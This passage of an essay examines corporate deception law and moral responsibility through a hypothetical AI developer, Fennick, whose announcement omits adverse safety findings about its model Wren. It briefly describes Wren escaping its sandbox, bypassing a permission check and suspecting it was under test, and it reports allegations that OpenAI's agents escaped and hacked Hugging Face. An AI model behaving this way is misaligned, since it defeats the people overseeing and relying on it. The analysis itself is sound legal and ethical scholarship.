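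The bank's crime also required wilfulness, which the jury couldn't establish just by adding up what employees knew. The judge instructed the jurors that the bank acted wilfully if an employee had wilfully failed to file the reports, or if the failure resulted from the organisation's flagrant indifference to its duties. The second option comes close to attributing an attitude to the bank itself, but indifference to a duty is different from wanting to deceive someone.

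In "separate rounds", the court's reasoning about knowledge would mean that Fennick "knows" its announcement will mislead people, although nobody at Fennick knows this. The researchers know about the four adverse findings, the coordinator knows that the final text leaves out four findings, and communications knows that customers take announcements as complete. Together, these facts imply that customers will be over-reassured.

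That makes Fennick sound like the three heads in "foreseen", who know what will happen but don't aim at it, though the heads realized that a false belief would result before they decided to publish. In "separate rounds" nobody realized this, so nobody could accept it. Even if accepting a foreseen false belief is enough for deception, then, an investor needs more than the employees' combined knowledge, which can show what Fennick was in a position to foresee but not that it went ahead in spite of it.

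### Scienter in US securities fraud

American investors usually sue companies for fraud under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5. The rule forbids false statements of important facts, and omissions of important facts that make what the company did say misleading. An announcement can therefore violate it even if every sentence is true. Suppose Fennick's shares trade on a stock exchange and people bought them because of the Wren announcement.

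An investor must also prove scienter, the state of mind that securities fraud requires. The Supreme Court has defined it as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, but appeals courts also accept recklessness. According to the Seventh Circuit's *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Incorporated* (2008), a defendant has scienter if he knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded a substantial risk that it was. Recklessness here means an extreme departure from ordinary care, where the danger was so obvious that the defendant must have been aware of it.

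This standard is easier to meet than the traditional philosophical definition of deception. An investor suing over "foreseen" would normally succeed on this point by showing that the heads knew the announcement was misleading. The investor wouldn't have to show that they wanted readers to believe anything false. "Separate rounds" is more likely to be ordinary carelessness, which isn't scienter.

Congress made these suits harder to bring in 1995. A complaint must now describe particular facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter, one at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Judges apply this test before investors can demand the company's internal documents. In the cases below, the courts therefore mostly decided whether a complaint alleged enough to continue, without settling what the people involved knew.

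### Whose state of mind counts

In Southland v. INSpire (2004), the Fifth Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts, looked at the officials who made or issued the statement rather than relying on the collective knowledge of the company's staff. The rule also covers officials who order or approve a statement, and those who supply information or language for it, so it is somewhat broader than the speaker-only rule people often describe.

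The heads in "foreseen" approved the announcement, so their knowledge counts under this rule. In "separate rounds", the researchers supplied the findings but didn't know the final text would mislead anyone. The chief executive's interview wouldn't count as fraud either, unless he was reckless, because he believed what he said, and so did the people who wrote the announcements he relied on.

In *Tellabs*, the Seventh Circuit considered a complaint against a telecommunications equipment maker that had told investors its main product was "still going strong" and demand for the successor was very strong. According to the complaint, Tellabs was shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of the old product to customers who hadn't ordered it, and had to lease extra storage space for the returns. It shipped none of the new product during the period in question. Its shares peaked at $67 in that period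 and fell to just under $16 when it announced a large drop in revenue.

Judge Richard Posner first explained how a company could innocently make such a false statement. Suppose a clerk accidentally overstates the company's earnings, and senior managers announce the figure in good faith. The company has no scienter, even if the managers were careless in missing the mistake. Posner thought a group could have a collective intent, as when a panel of judges all agree on a decision. But combining a clerk's mistake with a manager's announcement would attribute to the company a state of mind that none of its employees had.

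He then imagined General Motors announcing sales of one million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. An investor could infer that the company had scienter without being able to name a guilty person, because officials who knew the truth must have approved such a dramatic announcement. Similarly, Posner found it very hard to believe that none of the senior managers behind Tellabs's statements knew how its two most important products were selling. He accepted that the investors had shown a strong inference of scienter.

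In Posner's SUV example, a guilty individual exists but is unidentified. If it turned out that everyone at General Motors sincerely believed the figure of a million SUVs, the inference of guilt would fail. The example therefore doesn't show, as some people think, that a company can commit fraud without any guilty individual.

This argument wouldn't help an investor much if she sued over "separate rounds", because four missing findings out of ten are much easier to overlook than a million missing cars. It might help her more in "foreseen" if she could show that all three heads routinely compare the draft with the final text, since it would then be hard to believe that they hadn't noticed.

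The Third Circuit's *City of Roseville Employees' Retirement System v. Horizon Lines, Inc.* (2011) shows how a case can fail when the people who know the truth are not the people who speak. Horizon was a shipping company that did about a third of its business between the United States and Puerto Rico. Three of its managers fixed prices on these routes with competitors from 2002 to 2008 and later pleaded guilty. Meanwhile, senior executives told investors that the company was doing well there because of factors such as good customer relationships and market discipline.

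The trial court found that the managers had scienter but hadn't made the statements. It found that the executives had made false statements, but that the complaint didn't sufficiently support an inference of scienter. It dismissed the claims against the company and the executives, and the Third Circuit agreed. The appeals judges held only that the facts would be insufficient even if a company could have scienter without a guilty individual, and they left open whether it can. They considered the facts nothing like Posner's SUV example, because Horizon did have a business in Puerto Rico.

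Judge Thomas Ambro dissented because he thought the executives were probably at least reckless themselves, not because he wanted to combine the managers' knowledge with the executives' words. The judges therefore disagreed mainly about what the five executives knew. Investors had repeatedly asked the executives how Horizon kept raising its prices in a shrinking market. The chief financial officer had also left two weeks before the company announced the investigation, reportedly giving up $4 million in stock options.

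### The three categories in Omnicare

The Sixth Circuit's *In re Omnicare, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2014) tried to find a middle way. In an earlier case, the same court had suggested that a company knows whatever any of its employees learns at work. It now narrowed this to the states of mind of three kinds of people:

- the person who made the statement
- anyone who authorised, requested, prepared, reviewed or approved it beforehand, or supplied information for it, including anyone who suggested leaving something out
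- any senior manager or director who ratified, recklessly disregarded or tolerated it afterwards

The court took this list from an article by the legal scholars Patricia Abril and Ann Morales Olazábal. The article's list had a fourth item, the corporation itself, which the judges left out as "highly theoretical".

Omnicare supplied medicines to elderly people. Its head of internal audit, John Stone, allegedly found that its pharmacies had been submitting false claims to the government's health insurance programmes. The company's annual reports still stated that it believed it was complying with the law in all material respects. The Sixth Circuit held that Stone's knowledge counted as Omnicare's because he was a senior manager and had supplied information for the reports. The court didn't count the knowledge of two other executives, because the complaint hadn't connected them closely enough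 to the reports or the audits.

The investors still lost because the court found too few facts to suggest that Omnicare intended to defraud anyone. The audits covered particular claims, while the annual reports spoke of compliance only in general terms. A long time also passed before the problems became public, and the only financial motive in the complaint was a general wish to make money. So an employee's knowledge can count as the company's without establishing scienter.

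At Fennick, legal and communications belong to the second category because they suggested omissions. But including more people helps an investor only if at least one of them has a guilty state of mind. In "separate rounds", the researchers' knowledge of the sandbox incident would probably count as Fennick's, as Stone's counted as Omnicare's, but an investor would still have to show that someone knew or recklessly ignored that the announcement was misleading. In "foreseen", all three heads reviewed and approved the text, so their knowledge gives Fennick scienter.

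One difference would help Fennick's investors. The draft and the announcement describe the same tests in the same amount of detail, so the discrepancy between them is more striking than the one between Stone's audits and Omnicare's annual reports. If somebody leaked the draft, a judge might let the suit continue even if "separate rounds" were the true explanation. Fennick would then have to hand over its emails, which might show that nobody had noticed the discrepancy.

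The third category makes the most difference when a false statement is "left uncorrected". If a director reads the newspaper articles, realises that the announcement misled people and does nothing, her state of mind counts even though she had no part in writing the announcement. *Southland* has no equivalent category. A junior press officer who reads the same articles probably wouldn't count under either rule.

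The executive in "designed" is harder to classify. She never saw the announcement, so she didn't obviously order, prepare or approve it. She might count as having authorised it, since Fennick could publish only what her rules allowed, but a court could find that reading too broad. If so, Devlin's idea of a fraudulent division describes what she did better than either American rule.

Later investors have had the same difficulty connecting what employees know with what their company says. In Jackson v. Abernathy (2020), investors sued over a company's claims about the protection its surgical gowns provided, alleging that several employees knew the gowns had failed tests. The Second Circuit ruled against them because they hadn't connected these employees' knowledge to the people responsible for the claims. It still accepted that a false statement could, in very rare cases, be dramatic enough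 to support an inference about the company as a whole. This case is closer to Fennick's than the others because it also involved a public safety claim and internal tests that contradicted it.

### Whether courts should add minds together

The main argument against combining employees' states of mind is that it would treat carelessness, such as failing to pass on a message, as fraud. In a company with 50,000 employees, someone will know something that contradicts almost any public statement. The Sixth Circuit worried that a company could be liable for a statement about a product because a junior employee, perhaps in another country, knew it was false. Lawyers could search the company's emails after every fall in its share price and would usually find such an employee.

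The opposite worry is that companies will benefit from keeping their speakers ignorant. The Sixth Circuit quotes the legal writer Craig Griffin, who argued that if one person must hold all the guilty knowledge, a company can stop its departments from communicating and remain in "conscious ignorance". Abril and Olazábal pointed out that a company's policies, or its quiet encouragement, can also lead to an offence with no identifiable culprit.

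Courts have some ways to deal with deliberate ignorance. An executive who orders researchers not to tell her about failed tests may be reckless or wilfully blind. The Sixth Circuit also thought its rule would apply to companies that encourage staff to shield managers from bad news, because the staff who contribute to a misleading statement may have a guilty state of mind.

However, a company can also benefit from ignorance that nobody planned. Suppose Fennick considers hiring someone to compare every draft with the final text. If she finds nothing, Fennick has wasted her salary. If she finds that a missing warning makes the text misleading, Fennick must either restore it and perhaps lose customers, or publish anyway and risk a fraud suit. If Fennick doesn't hire her, it keeps the customers and avoids scienter. Nobody at Fennick has to reason this way for the incentive to work. Companies that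 never got round to hiring a checker could do better than those that did, much as in "kept because it works".

Combining everyone's knowledge would remove this advantage but create another bad incentive. Fennick's lawyers would have a reason to discourage researchers from writing worried emails, because each one would become part of what the company knew. In documents from the Meta case, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their work, which suggests that this concern is realistic. If researchers write less down, the company may also learn less about its own products.

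I think the argument against aggregation is stronger for fraud, because calling someone a fraud implies dishonesty, and no one in "separate rounds" is dishonest. The incentive to stay ignorant is a good reason to hold Fennick liable for something, but legislators can write laws against misleading statements that don't require intent. That option was less available in 1952, when Lord Justice Romer observed that the law recognised no intermediate stage between fraud and innocence. The buyers' lawyer could only reserve the question of negligence, because an earlier decision prevented him from arguing it in the Court of Appeal.

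### Attribution in Canada

Courts sometimes decide whose state of mind counts based on a law's purpose. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Aquino v. Bondfield Construction Co* (2024), John Aquino was the directing mind of two construction companies. He and his accomplices used false invoices to take millions of dollars from them. After the companies became insolvent, the people managing their affairs tried to recover the money for creditors. Bankruptcy law required them to show that the companies themselves had intended to defraud, defeat or delay a creditor.

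Aquino's companies were in one sense his victims, which is often a reason not to treat his intent as theirs. Posner, for example, thought that a company isn't guilty of fraud when an employee hides his embezzlement from it, because the employee isn't acting on its behalf. The Supreme Court of Canada nevertheless attributed Aquino's intent to the companies, which allowed the creditors to benefit. In a similar dispute decided the same day, it refused to attribute a fraudster's state of mind to a property business. Mach (2024) reports in *SCC takes flexible approach to corporate attribution doctrine in bankruptcy and insolvency* that the court said in both cases that judges must apply attribution "purposively, contextually, and pragmatically".

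This makes attribution more flexible, but someone must still have intended the fraud. The court held that Aquino's own fraudulent intent could be attributed to his companies, not that several innocent intents could add up to a fraudulent one. The decision would therefore help little against Fennick in "separate rounds", where no one intends to defraud. In "foreseen", a court could attribute the heads' knowledge to Fennick, but the heads have no intent to defraud unless accepting the false belief they foresaw is enough.

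### An inferred intention in Australia

In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the High Court of Australia moved further away from looking for one guilty mind. Productivity Partners ran a college with online courses, some costing as much as $20,000. The government paid the fees, and students became liable to repay them, plus 20%, if they were still enrolled after a set date. The college recruited most of its students through agents, who earned a 20% commission on the fee when a student stayed enrolled past that date.

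The college had two safeguards against agents enrolling people who couldn't do the course or didn't know they were taking on a debt. Staff phoned applicants, usually about 48 hours after they applied, when the agent wouldn't be there. The college also withdrew students who didn't take part in the first weeks of the course and couldn't be contacted. In September 2015, after enrolments had fallen, it stopped these withdrawals and replaced the phone call with one that the agent started and listened to.

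The High Court held that this system was unconscionable, which Australian consumer law forbids. It rejected the college's argument that the college was liable only if it intended students to come to harm. In the companion appeal, *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the court also held that Blake Wills, a senior executive at the college's parent company, was knowingly concerned in the conduct. He had to know the essential facts that made the conduct unconscionable, but he didn't have to know that it was unconscionable. The Federal Court later imposed substantial penalties on the college, its parent company and a senior figure, according to Sprintlaw's *Selected cases*.

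Justice Michelle Gordon, drawing on Bant's theory of systems intentionality, wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems, and inferred what the college intended from how it had dismantled its safeguards. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, says that Gordon and Justice James Edelman separately applied reasoning consistent with Bant's theory, and that two more of the seven judges arguably endorsed Gordon's analysis. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, argues that English courts have begun to reason similarly in cases about parent companies' duties, though those cases concern negligence.

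The decision doesn't show that a company can commit fraud without a guilty individual, because unconscionable conduct is a different wrong from deceit and the college's senior staff knew the risks when they removed the safeguards. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* notes that the college was liable even without evidence that its decision makers wanted students to suffer. In this respect, the case resembles one in which harm is foreseen but not intended.

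Gordon's reasoning would be harder to apply to "separate rounds". Fennick's review rules could be evidence of what the company intends, but Fennick hasn't removed a safeguard it knew was protecting readers. Suppose someone used to compare every draft with the final text and often restored a warning. If Fennick abolished her job because announcements with warnings were getting worse press, a judge could infer a good deal about the company's intentions without asking what the coordinator intended.

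## Rules that judge the statement and not the mind behind it

A judge who reasons as Gordon did still has to find out what the company intended. Legislators can avoid that problem by writing a rule about the statement itself. Under such a rule, a regulator only has to show that Fennick's announcement was likely to mislead people. It makes no difference whether the people who wrote it were dishonest or careless.

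### The FTC's test for deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In a policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) told Congress what it looks for in every case:

- There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
- Those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

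The Commission repeated this test in the Federal Register (2016). The test is whether a statement is likely to mislead, so nobody has to show that it misled anyone.

Under these rules, what the company knew or wanted matters only as evidence. If a company meant to convey a certain message, the FTC presumes that consumers who took it that way were reasonable. It also presumes that a missing fact is material if the seller "knew, or should have known" that ordinary consumers would need it. The FTC justifies this second presumption by saying that the seller intended the omission to have an effect, which is odd, because a seller who merely should have known may not have intended anything.

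The FTC considers an advertisement as a whole, quoting a court's phrase, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". True claims can be deceptive if they lead consumers to a reasonable but false belief that the missing information would have corrected. Fennick's announcement fits that description well, and the FTC presumes that safety information is material. The result is the same in all five cases because the text is the same. The FTC could win without a memo from the executive in "designed", though having one would make its job easier.

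Companies aren't liable for every misreading. The FTC gives the example of the few people who think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But misleading a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough to make a company liable.

The FTC sometimes needs evidence, such as a survey, of what consumers take a company to be implying. It once dismissed a complaint against a firm that sold unmarked craft products in Alaska. The FTC's lawyers had argued that buyers would assume Alaska natives had made the products by hand, but hadn't shown that buyers did. The case against Fennick is easier because the company did more than offer a product for sale. Still, a survey of its readers could decide the matter.

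Fennick's best defence may be that its readers would look up the full technical report. The FTC judges an advertisement by its audience, so it would judge a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. If Fennick had written only for AI researchers, who would probably open the report, the omission might have been harmless. This defence is weaker for an announcement to the general public. The FTC warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, since many people read only the headline, and that fine print may not be enough either.

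### What California forbids AI companies to say

California has a more specific rule for AI companies, which came into force in January 2026. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) bars "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from these models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are doing so.

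The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that misleads people about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

Even if Fennick is a large developer, its announcement might not fall under the law, because the law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

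Fennick could argue that a model reading some files outside its sandbox is nowhere near a catastrophe. It would be harder to say the same of finding 5, that Wren stays below the threshold for serious help with biological weapons, because that finding is clearly about catastrophic risk. Finding 10, that Wren often suspected it was in a test, weakens finding 5 just as it weakens finding 6. The announcement could therefore be misleading about catastrophic risk even if the sandbox incident had never happened.

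SB 53 isn't limited to formal documents, so it could also cover the interview in which Fennick's chief executive said the company's tests had never found a serious problem.

### Whose good faith counts

The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators added this exception after the committee first approved the bill, to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

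SB 53 doesn't specify whose good faith counts when several people wrote a statement. One could look only at the people who published it, or at everyone whose decisions shaped it. These readings give different results in "designed":

| Case | Did the publishers act in good faith? | Did everyone who shaped the text? | Was the statement reasonable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate rounds | yes | yes | probably not |
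| Foreseen | probably not | probably not | no |
| Designed | yes | no | no |
| Kept because it works | yes | yes | probably not |
| Left uncorrected | yes, at the time | yes, at the time | probably not |

If "designed" referred only to the publishers' intent, companies would benefit from keeping the publishers ignorant. It makes more sense for the word to also cover the intent of the executive whose rules shaped the text.

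Even in "separate rounds", legal was trying to keep findings away from plaintiffs. Wanting to avoid a lawsuit isn't dishonest in itself, but some people might doubt that legal acted in good faith, and a judge might look harder at a team that does this every time.

In "left uncorrected", the exception concerns Fennick's original statement, which it made before anyone had noticed the problem. A week of silence afterwards isn't obviously a new statement. But if Fennick repeated the announcement after its staff had read the newspapers, it could hardly claim good faith the second time.

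### Why reasonableness matters in "separate rounds"

The statement must be reasonable and made in good faith, so in "separate rounds" Fennick has to defend what it published as well as its employees' honesty. If good faith were enough, Fennick would escape liability. The coordinator may have behaved reasonably in following the rules she was given. But comparing the draft with the final text would have taken only a few minutes, and a company that publishes safety claims without doing so is harder to call reasonable.

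A judge can reach this conclusion without deciding what Fennick believed or intended, and without combining what different employees knew. Romer noticed a gap between fraud and innocence, and SB 53 fills it with a standard close to ordinary negligence.

Fennick could still win if the top of the announcement had linked to a clear one-page summary of the four adverse findings, because a judge might think it reasonable to expect readers to see them. A first mistake under a sensible review procedure might also be excusable. The "kept because it works" case is harder to excuse, because Fennick had years to notice that its announcements never contained bad news.

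The rule also changes whether Fennick should hire someone to compare every draft with the final text. Suppose this person costs $200,000 a year. Fennick publishes ten announcements a year, each about a model with four adverse findings, and two teams review them as in the earlier toy model. About 3.2 of the ten lose all their warnings. If each of those breaks the law and carries the maximum penalty, the hire saves money as long as the state catches more than about 6% of them. With the original $10 million maximum, the threshold would have been about 0.6%.

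The penalty under SB 53 depends on how serious the violation is, so an honest mistake would probably cost Fennick much less than the $1 million maximum. Even the maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in over $500 million, so bad publicity might worry it more.

### Accusations against OpenAI in 2026

It isn't clear that anyone has yet tried to enforce SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking another part of the law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May 2026, OpenAI promised in a published framework to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI then released models without these tiers and broke the law at least three times during the year.

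OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices fit legal requirements. If the Midas Project is right, the reply could itself count as a misleading statement about compliance. The exception would then matter, because OpenAI's staff might have sincerely and reasonably thought that their assessments under the older framework were enough.

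California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone further, but apparently by a different legal route. His office opened a formal investigation in August after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. It announced a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

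The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its title page, not SB 53. The office alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, and that these assurances misled customers and the public. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

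These allegations differ from the Fennick example because they concern supposedly untrue assurances, whereas Fennick published true findings and left others out. But they raise the same problem of divided knowledge, because the people who wrote OpenAI's assurances may not have known what was happening in the test environments. Under a rule that judges only the statement, no one would need to find out whether they knew.

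### The eight states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and not adequately disclosing known risks. They also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others. The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works.

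Many state consumer protection laws resemble the FTC's test, but some cover a missing fact only if the company intended people to rely on the omission. A state with such a law might find it easier to challenge what OpenAI said about safety than what the company left out. In "separate rounds", Fennick could use the same distinction, since everything it said was true and nobody intended anything by the omissions.

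Florida sued OpenAI in June. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state accuses the company of deceptive trade practices, fraudulent misrepresentation and negligence, among other things. If the state can't prove the guilty mind that fraud requires, it could still win on another claim.

Attorneys general often accuse companies of dishonesty even where they may not have to prove it. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal warnings. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said OpenAI was "lying to Iowans". Evidence of what a company knew can persuade a judge, and an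 accusation of lying attracts more press coverage than an accusation that statements were likely to mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep improving them, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It added that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. This reply defends the product more than it defends OpenAI's statements about the product. A company can have better safeguards than its rivals and still give people an exaggerated idea of how safe its product is.

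### Whether such rules make companies say less

A company that publishes nothing about its safety tests can't easily mislead anyone about them. If honest mistakes can lead to penalties, Fennick's lawyers may recommend deleting all ten findings, and might replace them with a sentence like "Safety is at the heart of everything we do". The FTC generally doesn't pursue obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, so a sentence that vague could carry the least legal risk.

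This would be a loss, since outsiders learn much of what they know about AI models from what companies choose to publish. But the rule would change what lawyers want to delete. Under the FTC's test, cutting the warnings while keeping the good news is riskier than publishing everything, because it makes the remaining sentences misleading, so they would have to choose between publishing both and publishing neither.

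Mandatory disclosure makes it harder for a company to withhold what it knows. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The Assembly committee cites a comparison with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. A ban on false statements wouldn't have forced tobacco companies to publish their research.

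SB 53 also lets a developer redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Fear of a lawsuit isn't on the list, so if findings 7 and 8 belonged in the report, Fennick's lawyers couldn't redact them for the reason they gave.

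Disclosure only partly answers the objection. The duty covers only catastrophic risk, so Fennick could still say nothing about less serious problems. The committee also notes that the bill sets no standards for what these disclosures contain. A summary has to leave things out, and if the researchers never include finding 9, there is no redaction to explain. Readers of a short announcement may also never open the report.

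The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should reassure companies that check their work. To test whether the law has made other companies say less, researchers could count the adverse findings in announcements from before and after January 2026. They would have to allow for changes in the models, since a newer model may have more problems to report.

### Whether a company that breaks these rules is a deceiver

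The FTC calls a statement "deceptive" if it is likely to mislead, whatever the speaker intended. Philosophers would call such a statement misleading, or say that it would be misleading if people believed it. Even Krstić's functional account of deception requires more, so the first announcement from a new review procedure can count as deceptive under the FTC's test but not under his account.

Federal law separates deceptive conduct from dishonest conduct. In its *Letter to Sens Cantwell and Wicker re 13b Reform* (2021), the advocacy group TechFreedom pointed out that Congress had set a higher standard, "dishonest or fraudulent", for one of the FTC's main ways of obtaining money from companies. The group opposed a proposal to let the FTC obtain money whenever it showed that conduct was unfair or deceptive. Under the arrangement TechFreedom defended, a company that had merely been deceptive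 would normally be ordered to stop, and would have to pay if it disobeyed.

SB 53 uses the words "false or misleading" for companies' statements, not "deceptive". But because of the exception, a company that loses has also failed to show good faith or reasonableness. In "separate rounds", the fair criticism is that Fennick was careless, and in "foreseen" it is that the heads knew what readers would believe. The penalty clause doesn't distinguish between the two, although a judge could when deciding how serious the violation was. If the judge doesn't say which it was, people who read only that Fennick "misled the public about AI risk" will probably assume that someone there meant to.

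## Who answers for a misleading statement that no one intended

In "separate rounds", nobody at Fennick meant to mislead anyone. But suppose a hospital concludes from the announcement that Wren's tests found no problems, and gives Wren access to patient records without extra safeguards. Wren then gets round a permission check, as it did in finding 7, and sends out private files. The patients will want to know who is to blame, and being told that nobody meant to mislead the hospital won't do much to answer them.

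### The ferry and Pettit's three conditions

In 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and sank, and almost two hundred people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Managers had earlier turned down captains' requests for a warning light on the bridge. An official inquiry found that the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, was extremely sloppy about safety. Even so, as List explains in *Group Responsibility* (2019), the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm, partly because it first required a guilty individual.

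Pettit used this case in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) to argue that we should hold companies themselves responsible. On his account, we can fairly hold an agent responsible for a choice if:

1. the choice is morally significant, because the agent can do something good or bad, right or wrong,
2. the agent has the understanding and evidence it needs to judge its options, and
3. the agent has enough control to act on that judgement.

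Fennick's choice was morally significant, even though nobody there saw it that way. It could have published all ten findings, or published six and said there were others, and customers' decisions about safeguards depended on what it did. The ferry's captain similarly didn't see himself as choosing whether to sail with the doors open.

Fennick also had the information to judge what was at stake, since its files contained all ten findings. List thinks a company is at least as well placed as any individual to find out what its actions will do. It is less clear that Fennick could have made a moral judgement from this information, because none of its reviewers has the job of objecting that readers will be misled. Altner (2022), in *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility*, argues that some groups are organised in a way that makes them rational but not capable of moral agency. Fennick would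 be such a group if its rules prevented anyone from raising a moral objection. But if it has cancelled other projects because they were wrong, it has the ability to make moral judgements and didn't use it here.

Control is the most puzzling condition, because a company acts only through its staff, and they control what they do. Pettit compares a company to boiling water in a sealed flask. A particular molecule cracks the flask, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, if Fennick's usual lawyer had been ill, a colleague with the same instructions would probably have removed findings 7 and 8. List adds that a company controls what it does only if it has alternatives and its own decisions make the difference. Fennick's merging rule made the difference, since all ten findings would have survived if the rule had required both teams to object.

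All this assumes that Fennick is an agent, which depends on arguments such as List and Pettit's that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds.

### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap is a harm for which individuals bear less blame in total than seems appropriate. In the extreme case, which Braham and van Hees call a responsibility void in *Voids or Fragmentation*, no individual is responsible. Pettit worries that if we never blame companies, people will be able to do harm together without anyone having to answer for it.

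List believes in corporate responsibility but denies that a company must be to blame whenever its members aren't. He imagines a freak accident in a town centre, where pedestrians happen to converge in a way nobody could have foreseen, and some get hurt in the stampede. If the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly, nobody is to blame. When no member of a company is to blame, there is therefore reason to look at the company, but it is responsible only if it meets the conditions for responsibility itself.

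The ferry isn't a clear example of a void. The crewman was asleep when he should have been working, and managers had refused a cheap warning light. Braham and van Hees mention the sinking as a case where a void would let "culpable managers off the hook", which suggests they think some managers were at fault.

"Separate rounds" is a better candidate. Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome if she is capable of acting responsibly, her action helped cause the outcome, and she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to do so. An action counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. Legal's cuts were a cause by this definition, because together with communications' cuts and the merging rule they were enough to remove every warning, and without them two warnings would have survived.

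Legal could also have made a safer choice by striking none of the four adverse findings. In the earlier toy model, communications strikes each finding it receives with probability 1/2, so the chance that no warning survived would have been (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. By striking two, legal raised that chance to (1/2)², or 25%, which is four times as high.

But legal may have had no reason to think about that risk. Braham and van Hees describe responsibility voids that arise when everyone has a justified but false belief that rules out what actually happens. If legal had good reason to believe that communications never deletes warnings, and communications believed the same about legal with equally good reason, neither is responsible. Braham and van Hees think these conditions are peculiar in committees but are less sure about other settings. Fennick's reviewers work separately, so their beliefs might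 be justified for the first announcement. Those beliefs would be harder to justify after several announcements, because the reviewers can read what the company publishes.

Pettit's own argument for voids uses the discursive dilemma, in which a group reaches a conclusion that every member rejects. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call this kind of argument too quick. When Fennick's three teams voted on whether the company would gain from a false belief, each could have helped block the conclusion by voting against all three premises. If such strategic voting is acceptable, every team is partly responsible for the result. Pettit's void arises only if the teams had to vote according to their beliefs.

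Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, agree about the discursive dilemma but show that responsibility voids can arise elsewhere even if strategic voting is allowed. In their example, three experts vote on a farm policy that goes ahead only if it creates no inequality and produces a food surplus if society needs one, but no surplus if it doesn't. An expert who wants the policy to go ahead can't tell whether voting "surplus" will help, because that depends on how the group votes on "need". The experts may therefore reject the policy even though none of them had a clearly better way to vote.

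Safety findings can depend on each other in the same way. Finding 6, that Wren showed no sign of underperforming on purpose, is useful if finding 10 stays in but misleading if it is removed. A legal reviewer who can't see communications' copy doesn't know whether finding 10 will stay. However, Duijf and Van De Putte's general results don't cover procedures in which one member can settle an item alone, as any reviewer at Fennick can. The legal reviewer could have struck finding 6 to keep it from misleading readers, or struck all ten findings to prevent the whole false impression. Few people would call that a reasonable way to do her job. Whether she is responsible therefore depends mostly on what we can reasonably expect of her.

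### What each person did wrong

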